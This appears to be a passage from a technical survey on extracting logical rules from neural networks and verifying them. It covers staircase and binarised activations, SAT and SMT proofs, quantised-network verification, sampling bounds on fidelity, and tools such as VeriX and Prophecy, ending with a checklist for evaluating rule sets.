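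Doubling can also change what a network computes, as a steeper activation function did in the four-row network for "a or b". In that network, the third doubling makes the output for a = −1 and b = 1 false. Bader and colleagues kept training until a doubling no longer increased the error significantly, but this test would detect such a change only if the training data contained the affected input. For the Monk's problems, they trained on all the available examples, probably all 432 possible robots, so the test was about as good as it could be, but few real problems allow training on every possible input.

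### Staircase activations

Using step functions from the start would avoid saturation altogether, but they are hard to train with gradient descent, the usual method. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. Because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump, a slight change usually has no effect. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes TELL, a network layer designed to be read as logical rules, which avoids this problem by replacing the step with a sigmoid that gradient descent can train.

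The discretised interpretable multilayer perceptron, or DIMLP, keeps the jumps but confines them to the first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer receives a single input variable and applies a staircase that approximates the logistic function σ. As *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) sets it out, the staircase has Θ steps and by default covers weighted sums from −5 to 5:

$$S(x) = \sigma\!\left(-5 + \frac{10}{\Theta}\left\lfloor \frac{\Theta\,(x+5)}{10} \right\rfloor\right)$$

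The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and outside this range S is constant. With ten steps, a weight of 1 and no bias, inputs of 2.3 and 2.9 both give σ(2), or about 0.88. For an input with weight $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the jumps occur at

$$\frac{1}{w_i}\left(-5 - b_i + \frac{10k}{\Theta}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \Theta$$

These positions divide the input space into boxes. Two inputs in the same box produce identical values in the first hidden layer, so they produce the same output, however many continuous layers follow. Running the network on one input from a box therefore proves a rule for the whole box. Thrun had to enlarge his boxes step by step to find how far a conclusion held, but here the first layer's weights determine the only places where the output can change.

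Bologna (2000), in *Rule extraction from a multilayer perceptron with staircase activation functions*, applied DIMLP to five public data sets and reported extracting rules in polynomial time that matched the network's responses 100% of the time. The match probably refers to the examples in the data. With 50 steps on each of 20 inputs, there are about 1.4 × 10³⁴ boxes, too many to run one by one. Unless P = NP, no method can extract complete and exact rules quickly in every case. Such rules would immediately show whether any input turns the output on, and that question is NP-hard for threshold networks, which a DIMLP with steep units in its later layers can imitate.

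Later results fit this reading. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* covers 25 data sets, and on almost all of them the rules with the highest fidelity came from boosted decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Fidelity must therefore have been below 100% for some of the other models. The exact boundaries are still valuable because they show precisely where a rule can start to fail, although a box containing no examples may have a different output from its neighbours.

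The computation required by the older extraction algorithm grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs, so moving from 20 inputs to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image multiplies it by about 2.4 million. Fidex avoids most of this computation by explaining one example at a time. At each step it adds the boundary that most increases the rule's fidelity on the available samples. FidexGlo uses Fidex to build rules for a whole data set. *Fidex and FidexGlo* applies the two algorithms to three benchmark problems with ensembles and support vector machines, then to three image problems with convolutional networks. Boutay and Bologna (2025) also use propositional rules to explain the classifications of convolutional networks. Fidex and FidexGlo choose boundaries by their fidelity on samples, so the rules are not guaranteed to be sound even though the boundaries are exact.

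Adding layers above the staircase activations does not necessarily make the rules more complex. *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) compares deep DIMLPs with ensembles of DIMLPs on the task of distinguishing handwritten fives from eights. Both produced similar numbers of rules, with similar numbers of conditions per rule.

### Binarised networks

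In a binarised network, every hidden unit outputs one of two values, and every weight is −1 or 1. To train one, programmers usually keep the step function that produces the two values when calculating the output, but treat it as a straight line when calculating gradients. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of such a network into Boolean logic.

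Take a neuron with n inputs, each −1 or 1. If k of the inputs have the same sign as their weights, the weighted sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. The network then rescales this sum with constants learned in training, a step called batch normalisation, and outputs 1 if the result is not negative. When the scaling factor is positive, all this amounts to comparing 2k − n with some constant c, so the neuron is on exactly when

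$$k \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{n + c}{2} \right\rceil$$

In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Batch normalisation adds 0.1 to the sum, multiplies by 0.06 and adds 0.1. The neuron is therefore on when x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.27. Each input is −1 or 1, so the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the neuron is off only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. This makes it equivalent to the rule "at least 1 of {x₁, not x₂}".

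Every binarised neuron is thus exactly an "at least M of N" rule, whereas Alexander and Mozer had to fit such rules to continuous weights with no guarantee that the activations would be extreme enough.

#### Proving a rule with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. To test a rule, one gives the solver a counting constraint for each neuron, the rule's conditions and the opposite of its conclusion. The rule is proved if no values satisfy them all, and any values that do include an input that breaks the rule. Because the units really have only two values, the solver proves every true rule it is given unless it runs out of time or memory.

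After each choice, the solver derives the values that the choice forces on other variables. Suppose x₄ is true exactly when at least two of {x₁, not x₂, x₃} hold. If the solver has set x₄ to false and x₁ to true, the other two conditions must fail, so x₂ must be true and x₃ false. If it has set x₁ and x₃ to true, x₄ must be true.

Earlier programs split each counting constraint into many simple "or" conditions with extra variables. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard instead changed the solver to keep a running count for each constraint, which made it more than 100 times faster.

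They tested how well binarised networks resist small changes to images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A network's verified accuracy is the share of test images that it provably classifies correctly whatever the change, provided that no pixel moves by more than a set limit. The smaller network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the larger had four and three. They compared both with published results for continuous networks of the same design:

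| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small, binarised | 97.44% | 89.29% | 0.016 s |
| | Small, continuous | 98.68% | 94.33% | 5.47 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large, binarised | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.118 s |
| | Large, continuous | 97.54% | 59.6% | 203.84 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small, binarised | 46.58% | 26.13% | 0.027 s |
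| | Small, continuous | 61.12% | 45.93% | 66.08 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large, binarised | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.178 s |
| | Large, continuous | 42.81% | 19.8% | 421.86 s |

Binarised networks are far faster to verify, but they lose a little accuracy on MNIST and a lot on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard describe verified accuracy as comparable in most cases, which seems generous, since the binarised network was more than ten percentage points behind in three of their eight comparisons. Its lead in the second pair of rows is partly due to the 120-second time limit, because the verifier for the continuous network ran out of time on 24.1% of the images.

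The speed is only partly due to binarisation. Jia and Rinard also trained the networks to be easy for the solver, by removing connections evenly across the layers and by penalising high counts in the constraints. Without the penalty, the large network for MNIST had an average count of 148.3, and the solver took an average of 2,443 seconds on each of 40 test images, with a limit of an hour. With the strongest penalty, the average count was 2.7 and the average time 0.005 seconds, but ordinary accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. The same penalty reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

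#### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can have bugs, so Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built one that writes out each proof for a separate checker, which they had formally verified down to its machine code. While developing the system, they found an error in their solver that ordinary testing had not revealed. It sometimes caused the solver to draw wrong conclusions from counting constraints.

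The benchmark has 960 questions about whether changing a few input bits can alter a binarised network's answer. For 125 of them, no such change alters the answer. The new solver proved this in all 125 cases, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. With older encodings, the best combination of solver and checker confirmed 77. Each tool had 500 seconds per question.

Yang and colleagues' program can also estimate how many inputs satisfy a condition. It adds random constraints, each of which roughly halves the set of solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 30 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. With a limit of 5,000 seconds for each tool, they obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for the older encoding.

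Counting of this kind could be very useful for rule extraction. Counting the inputs that turn the output on but meet no rule's conditions would estimate how much a rule set leaves uncovered over the whole input space, without depending on a sample. A factor of 1.8 is too coarse for a precise coverage figure, but it can distinguish a small gap from a very large one.

### Why exact analysis remains hard

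A binarised network has a finite number of hidden states, but 100 hidden units allow about 10³⁰. Deciding whether any input turns the output on is also NP-hard for these networks. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu's proof applies directly, because every unit in their construction can be written as a counting constraint, with a weight of 0 for each missing connection. Jia and Rinard's solving times of a few thousandths of a second therefore depend on how they trained their networks, and other binarised networks may take far longer.

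Quantised networks, which are standard on phones and embedded devices, restrict units less drastically. They store weights and activations as integers of a few bits, so an 8-bit unit has up to 256 levels instead of two. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying them is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input size, with no limit on time. Most researchers believe that verifying ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, which is NP-complete, is easier.

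The theorem depends on how the problem is stated. The network's description gives the number of bits in binary, so a short description can specify numbers with exponentially many bits. The property to be proved can combine these numbers bit by bit. Henzinger and colleagues use this to store a whole truth table in a single number.

None of that is possible at a fixed width of 8 bits, where the search for a counterexample is in NP because one run of the network is enough to check any proposed counterexample. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why tools for quantised networks lag behind, but at the widths in actual use the lag must have another cause.

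A likelier reason is that rounding breaks up the activation function. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU unit has two straight pieces, which suit linear programming, but a quantised one has a flat step for each level, and the solver has to handle individual bits. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner verified a network with 890 neurons, 784 of them inputs. The median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits, roughly doubling with each extra bit.

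Henzinger and colleagues later reduced the median time for a similar 6-bit network to 5 seconds. Much of the improvement came from first calculating a range for each unit, as in the worst-case bounds, and deleting the parts of the problem that the ranges rule out. They solved 318 of 391 problems with all their techniques, but only 107 without the ranges. But their success rate fell from 100% to 56% when they raised the permitted change in each pixel from one grey level to four. The conditions of an extracted rule usually allow far larger changes.

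### When a proof does not transfer

It would be convenient to prove a rule for a discrete copy of a network and then apply it to the original, or the other way round. Giacobbe and colleagues show that neither is safe. One branch of their example network halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5. After each step, the quantised versions drop whatever does not fit into their fractional bits. For an input of 1.5, the results are:

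| Step | Exact, or 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Subtract from 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If a result above 0.3 counts as true, the exact network gives true, the version with two fractional bits gives false, and the version with one fractional bit gives true. More bits do not steadily bring the answer closer to the exact network's, so a property proved at one precision may not hold at a higher or lower one.

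They then measured how often this happens in a trained network, using the classifier with 890 neurons. For 244 test images, they could determine both for the exact network and for five quantised versions whether a small change to the image could cause a misclassification:

| Bits | Exact network robust, quantised one not | Quantised network robust, exact one not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
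| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of the images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original. If images that a network already gets wrong count as not robust, as the paper's accuracy figures suggest, ordinary mistakes account for at least 21.3 percentage points of the 25.0%. The proofs still fail for those images, but measuring the accuracy would have revealed a problem. The rare failures at 9 and 10 bits are more worrying, because accuracy at those widths was about the same as the original's.

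In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, then calculated the largest possible difference between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender. The tightest bound on this difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every width. A proof that the difference never exceeds 15 points in the 10-bit network would therefore not hold for the 6-bit one.

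A proof transfers if its margin is larger than the rounding error. In the small example, using two fractional bits lowers the result by 0.125, so a conclusion that held by more than 0.125 would still hold for this input. The same worst-case arithmetic that bounds a unit's sum can bound the accumulated rounding error for all inputs. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) supports this view. Some properties of its small test networks hold at certain bit widths and fail at others, and the paper suggests that these properties were already close to failing.

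Ordinary computer arithmetic raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Most verifiers for continuous networks model them in exact real arithmetic, but the networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. According to Henzinger and colleagues, Jia and Rinard used this difference to find inputs misclassified by a network that a verifier had certified as robust.

Damage to the stored weights can also invalidate a proof, because the proof covers only the original weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses attackers who flip bits of a quantised network. For example, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 5 in two's complement changes it to −123.

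In principle, a discrete network can reproduce a continuous one exactly, so any proof about the outputs of one would also hold for the other. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, shows that threshold units with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can do this on Boolean inputs for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The size of the discrete network grows polynomially with the number of weights but exponentially with the depth. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that discrete units can express the same functions than for converting deep networks.

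### Codebook features in language models

Researchers have made activations in language models discrete mainly to interpret the models. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tune a model so that at chosen points it replaces its activation vector with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. These vectors are real-valued but fixed after training, so only the choice of vectors varies with the input. A researcher can collect the passages that select a given vector, guess what it represents and test the guess by making the model select that vector.

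A codebook provides a convenient set of levels but no bound. Choosing 8 vectors from a codebook of 1,000 allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ combinations at a single point in the model. The choice also depends on the continuous calculations before it, so a slight change in the input can replace one vector with a very different one. A vector that appears only in passages about football in the available data may appear in passages about other subjects in untested text. To prove a rule, one would have to establish which vectors its conditions allow and then calculate with the least favourable of them.

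## Checking extracted rules against the original network

Rules can look identical whether they come from a worst-case calculation, clustered activations or a decision tree. Anyone who has the network can check the rules against it. Running the network on many inputs is quick and exposes many false rules, but only a proof or a test of every input can show that a rule has no exceptions.

### What a clean sample shows

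Suppose that a network has 40 binary inputs. A tester draws 10,000 combinations at random and finds that the rules agree with the network on all of them. If the true share of disagreements is p, a sample of n inputs comes out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

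For 10,000 inputs the limit is 0.03%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same formula, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

Forty binary inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so a limit of 0.03% still allows some 330 million exceptions. A clean sample of a million would lower that to 3.3 million. If only one exception existed, the tester would have to try 95% of all the combinations to have a 95% chance of finding it.

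A sample of the whole input space can also leave an individual rule almost untested. If a rule has ten conditions, about one random input in 1,024 meets them all, so a sample of 10,000 tests the rule only about ten times. If all ten tests are clean, the upper limit on the share of covered inputs that break the rule is still 26%. It is much better to fix the ten values that the rule specifies and draw only the other 30 at random. Then 10,000 clean tests bring the limit back to 0.03%, or about 320,000 exceptions among the 1.07 billion inputs that the rule covers.

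The formula assumes that the rules were final before the tester drew the sample. If someone chose the rules because they fit certain data, a perfect score on the same data is very weak evidence that the rules match the network on other inputs.

### Why high fidelity is not soundness

Fidelity on test data is an average over inputs that resemble the test data, so a rule can score 99.9% and still fail on every input of some rare kind. A search for exceptions may find these failures easily.

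Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, give a good illustration. They tested Anchors, a program that picks out part of an image that should almost guarantee the network's classification by itself. They kept that part, replaced the rest with other images from the same dataset, and counted how many of 100 explanations survived without a single change of class:

| Replacements tried per explanation | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
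|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

A tester who tried only ten replacements would have accepted most of these explanations. The test is strict, since one failure in 1,000 counts against an explanation, and Anchors was not designed to give a full guarantee. But a sound rule must pass this test however many replacements the tester tries.

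### How hard it is to decide whether a rule holds

Wurm separates three questions about a rule set:

1. Do the rules hold for a given network?
2. Are they consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey them all?
3. Are they exhaustive, meaning that they leave at most one possible output for each input?

Only the first property concerns the original network. A rule set can be consistent and exhaustive but still wrong about that network, because it may describe a different one.

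Wurm proves that deciding whether rules hold is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for networks of threshold units with weights of −1, 0 and 1. A false rule therefore always has a short disproof, but no known method can confirm every true rule quickly. For a ReLU network, Wurm's disproof is a list of which units are on or off and which side of each of the rule's boundaries the input and output lie on. Given that list, the remaining conditions are linear, so linear programming can quickly find a matching input or show that there is none. However, a network with m units can have up to $2^m$ on/off patterns to check.

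Many hidden units are a bigger obstacle than many inputs. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the search for a violating input takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. With 20 such units, there are at most 1,048,576 on/off patterns to test, whatever the number of inputs. Without such a limit, the search is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The paper also fills a gap in an earlier proof by showing that, if a violating input exists, at least one can be written down in a reasonable number of digits, so anyone who claims to have refuted a rule can be asked to supply one.

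#### Consistency and exhaustiveness

Wurm shows that consistency and exhaustiveness are co-NP-hard to decide when conditions can be arbitrary combinations of ranges using "and", "or" and "not". Consistency is much easier to check for the rules that most extraction methods produce, which join conditions with "and" and conclude true or false. With binary inputs, such a set is inconsistent only if some input meets the conditions of two rules with opposite conclusions. If 500 rules conclude true and 500 conclude false, checking every opposing pair takes 250,000 comparisons, which a computer can finish in moments without running the network.

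Exhaustiveness remains hard to check even for these simple lists. Checking whether they cover every binary input means checking whether a set of "and" conditions joined by "or" is always true, which is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

A finite set of rules usually can't be exhaustive for real-valued outputs. Wurm proves that if a finite set of rules about ranges fixes the exact output of a ReLU network on every input, the network must be constant. The proof takes a small box of inputs in which the output varies and each rule's conditions hold either everywhere or nowhere. It then constructs a second network that shifts inputs slightly within the box before doing the original calculation. Inside the box, the second network produces only outputs that the original also produces there, so it satisfies the same rules while giving different outputs for some inputs.

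The theorem is less of an obstacle for most extracted rules, because they predict a class. The inputs that a ReLU network assigns to one class form a finite number of regions with flat sides. Rules can describe these regions exactly, although there may be far too many regions to list.

#### What this means in practice

Thrun proved extracted rules in 1995, and the work behind Prophecy, described below, also verified rules before Wurm, who writes that he knew of no earlier attempt. Both show that worst-case complexity need not prevent useful proofs on particular networks.

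A sensible procedure starts with the fastest checks. It compares the rules with one another, then samples inputs that meet each rule's conditions and searches for exceptions. A verifier then checks the remaining rules, first with quick bounds and then with case splits under a time limit. Each rule ends up proved, refuted or undecided. Keeping only the proved rules reduces coverage but preserves soundness.

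### Prophecy: learning a rule before proving it

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) observe in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* that the on/off pattern of a feedforward network's units reflects much of the network's logic. A pattern such as "unit 2 is on and unit 0 is off" can serve as a rule's condition. This idea became the basis of Prophecy, the tool described earlier that uses a decision tree to learn rules from one layer's activations. In the original version, a unit is on if its activation is above 0. The 2025 version also accepts other thresholds.

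Before attempting a proof, Prophecy can measure each rule's precision and recall on separate data. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the rule's conditions that have the predicted label, and recall is the share of inputs with that label that the rule covers. For the proof, Prophecy takes the rule with the most supporting examples for a class and uses the Marabou solver to search for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different class, with one query for each rival class.

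Gopinath and colleagues report two attempts at a proof for a network that recognises handwritten digits:

| | Rule for 5 | Rule for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Supporting training examples | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on test data | 100% | 94.66% |
| Recall on test data | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| Rival digits excluded by proof | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

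The fast proof of the rule for 5 is less impressive than it looks. The layer has ten units, one for each digit, so it is presumably the output layer, and the network chooses the digit with the highest output. The rule requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and keeps every other unit below that value except unit 9, which may reach 2,664. Eight of the nine comparisons therefore follow directly from the conditions, and the solver only had to exclude 9. The rule for 2 is a better test of the method because it concerns an earlier layer. The solver ran out of time on the queries for 0, 1 and 3.

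A precision of 94.66% does not necessarily refute the rule. Prophecy trained the tree to recognise images that the network correctly labels 2, so an image that the network mistakes for a 2 counts as an exception. The proof covers only the network's answer, and only for inputs within the box around the supporting examples.

The test data provide a weaker check on the rule for 5. If they were the usual 10,000 MNIST test images, about 690 met its conditions, and the rule held for all of them. The upper limit on the rule's error rate for similar images is then about 0.4%.

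#### Rules that fit by chance

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 images, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is correct. The two rules they print, one for correct answers and one for mistakes, both had 100% precision on the training images. On test images, precision fell to 67.0% for the correct-answer rule and 36.4% for the mistake rule.

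The printed percentages imply that there were 149 test images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. Always predicting "correct" would therefore be right 67.1% of the time. The rule for correct answers applied to 69 of the 100 correct answers and 34 of the 49 mistakes, or 69% of each, so it did not help distinguish them. These figures do not support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules show potential. With so many activations and only about 350 training images, some thresholds will separate correct answers from mistakes by chance.

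A finished proof would have removed this risk if it proved the right statement. In a later version of the 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues corrected the definitions of three properties they had checked for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A solver cannot detect that a property is defined incorrectly, so a person has to read the definition as carefully as the result.

### The price of a faster checker

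A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" can still produce sound rules, but they become longer. VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett compared with Anchors, can be used to measure how much longer. For a given image, it searches for a set of pixels such that, as long as they keep their values, changing the others by up to a set limit ε cannot change the class. This is in effect a rule about images close to the original.

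VeriX processes one pixel at a time, using a checker to test whether the class is certain to stay the same if that pixel varies along with all the pixels already freed. If the checker confirms this, the pixel is freed. Otherwise, it stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues prove that the explanation is sound if the checker is sound. If the checker is also complete, no single pixel in the explanation could be freed as well, though processing the pixels in a different order might have produced a smaller explanation.

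The same procedure works on Network 1, starting from the input where A, B and C are all true. A freed input can be either true or false. With an exact checker, A can be freed because the output is true whenever B and C are. Neither B nor C can then be freed, so the result is "if B and C are true, o is true". If the checker is instead the worst-case calculation with an activity threshold of 0.5, the guaranteed sum when A is free is only 0.2, below the required 0.549, so A stays fixed. B and C also stay fixed, and the result is the longer rule "if A, B and C are true, o is true". Both rules are sound, but the second covers half as many inputs.

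Wu and colleagues made this comparison on images, using Marabou as the complete checker and DeepPoly, which calculates bounds without case splits, as the incomplete one. They freed pixels either in random order or in order of sensitivity, starting with those that affect the network's confidence least:

| Images and order | Pixels, complete | Seconds, complete | Pixels, incomplete | Seconds, incomplete |
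|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, by sensitivity | 180.6 | 174.77 | 330.8 | 106.11 |
| Digits, random | 294.2 | 157.47 | 467.4 | 100.19 |
| Traffic signs, by sensitivity | 357.0 | 853.91 | 385.2 | 858.39 |
| Traffic signs, random | 383.5 | 814.18 | 400.2 | 816.38 |

For digits, with pixels checked in order of sensitivity, the incomplete checker cut the time by 39% but made the explanations 83% larger. For traffic signs, it saved no time, and the explanations grew by only 8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to ε, which was 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. When pixels can change so little, simple bounds are often enough to decide a check. Marabou's method is complete, but each check had a limit of 300 seconds, so some could end without an answer.

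#### Later versions

Improving the search has brought larger savings than weakening the checker. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which calculates how far changing each pixel could lower the predicted class's score and first frees the pixels that could lower it least. It also tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the check fails. For one traffic-sign network, the average time fell from 1,897.6 to 251.0 seconds and the average explanation shrank from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels. For a digit network, the time fell from 439.2 to 42.0 seconds, but the explanations barely shrank.

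*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a program that reuses work from one check in the next and switches between checking pixels in batches and one at a time. On networks with 100 hidden units, it was up to 16 times faster than batch testing alone. On a network with about 230,000 activations that was trained to be easy to verify, an explanation for a digit under the usual definition took about four hours and contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier found no change of class for any of those pixels, so they were all included because it timed out.

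De Palma and colleagues therefore report undecided pixels separately and let them vary in later checks, which makes changes of class easier to find. On the same network, the average explanation then had 457 pixels. FaVeX found a change of class for 207 of them and left 249 undecided, taking 74 minutes per image. These averages come from only three images, but separating needed conditions from undecided ones is a good idea for any rule set because it shows which conditions a better verifier might remove.

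### An accurate rule set without a guarantee

In July 2026 Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, described a pipeline for medical classification. They train an ordinary feedforward network, train a decision tree to imitate it, and turn the tree's paths into rules. They then discard rules that contribute little and use a program called NeuralLog to build a new network from the rest. The results for two datasets were:

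| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 94% | 77% |
| Accuracy of all extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Accuracy of the selected rules | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |
| Possible disagreement between selected rules and network | 2–14% | 4–50% |

The last row follows from the accuracies, assuming they refer to the same test cases. The low figure applies if the rules repeat all the network's mistakes, and the high one if the two are never wrong on the same case. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among the measures they report, but give no value for it. Selecting rules by their contribution raised accuracy for breast cancer by three percentage points, but this does not show how closely the rules match the network, because accuracy can rise while fidelity falls.

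The pipeline's guarantee covers only the new network. Alsowail and colleagues write that this network cannot make a prediction outside its rules, which is true because they built it from those rules. They acknowledge that the tree only approximates the original network, although elsewhere they call the translation exact. The rules would explain the predictions if a hospital used the new network for diagnosis, but if it kept the original network and showed doctors the same rules, the results would not guarantee that the explanation was correct for a given patient.

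Comparing the two networks' predictions on the test cases would take little work and would give the fidelity. A verifier could also test each rule against the original network over the whole plausible range of patients, because each rule is a list of limits on a few measurements. With only four or eight rules, this is well worth trying.

### A checklist for a rule set

1. Which network do the rules describe? It should be the one in use, with the same weights and numerical precision, and not a pruned, retrained or imitation version.
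2. Which inputs do they cover? A rule may apply to every possible input, to a box around some examples or only to small changes to one image.
3. Which levels do they use? For rules about hidden units, ask for the thresholds, whether any activations fall between levels, and whether the calculation used the least favourable value in each range.
4. Is the evidence a proof or a sample? For a proof, ask for the exact property, the program that proved it and the number of timeouts. For a sample, ask how many inputs met each rule's conditions and whether anyone used the same data to choose the rules.
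5. What is the coverage for each output, and what happens when no rule applies?
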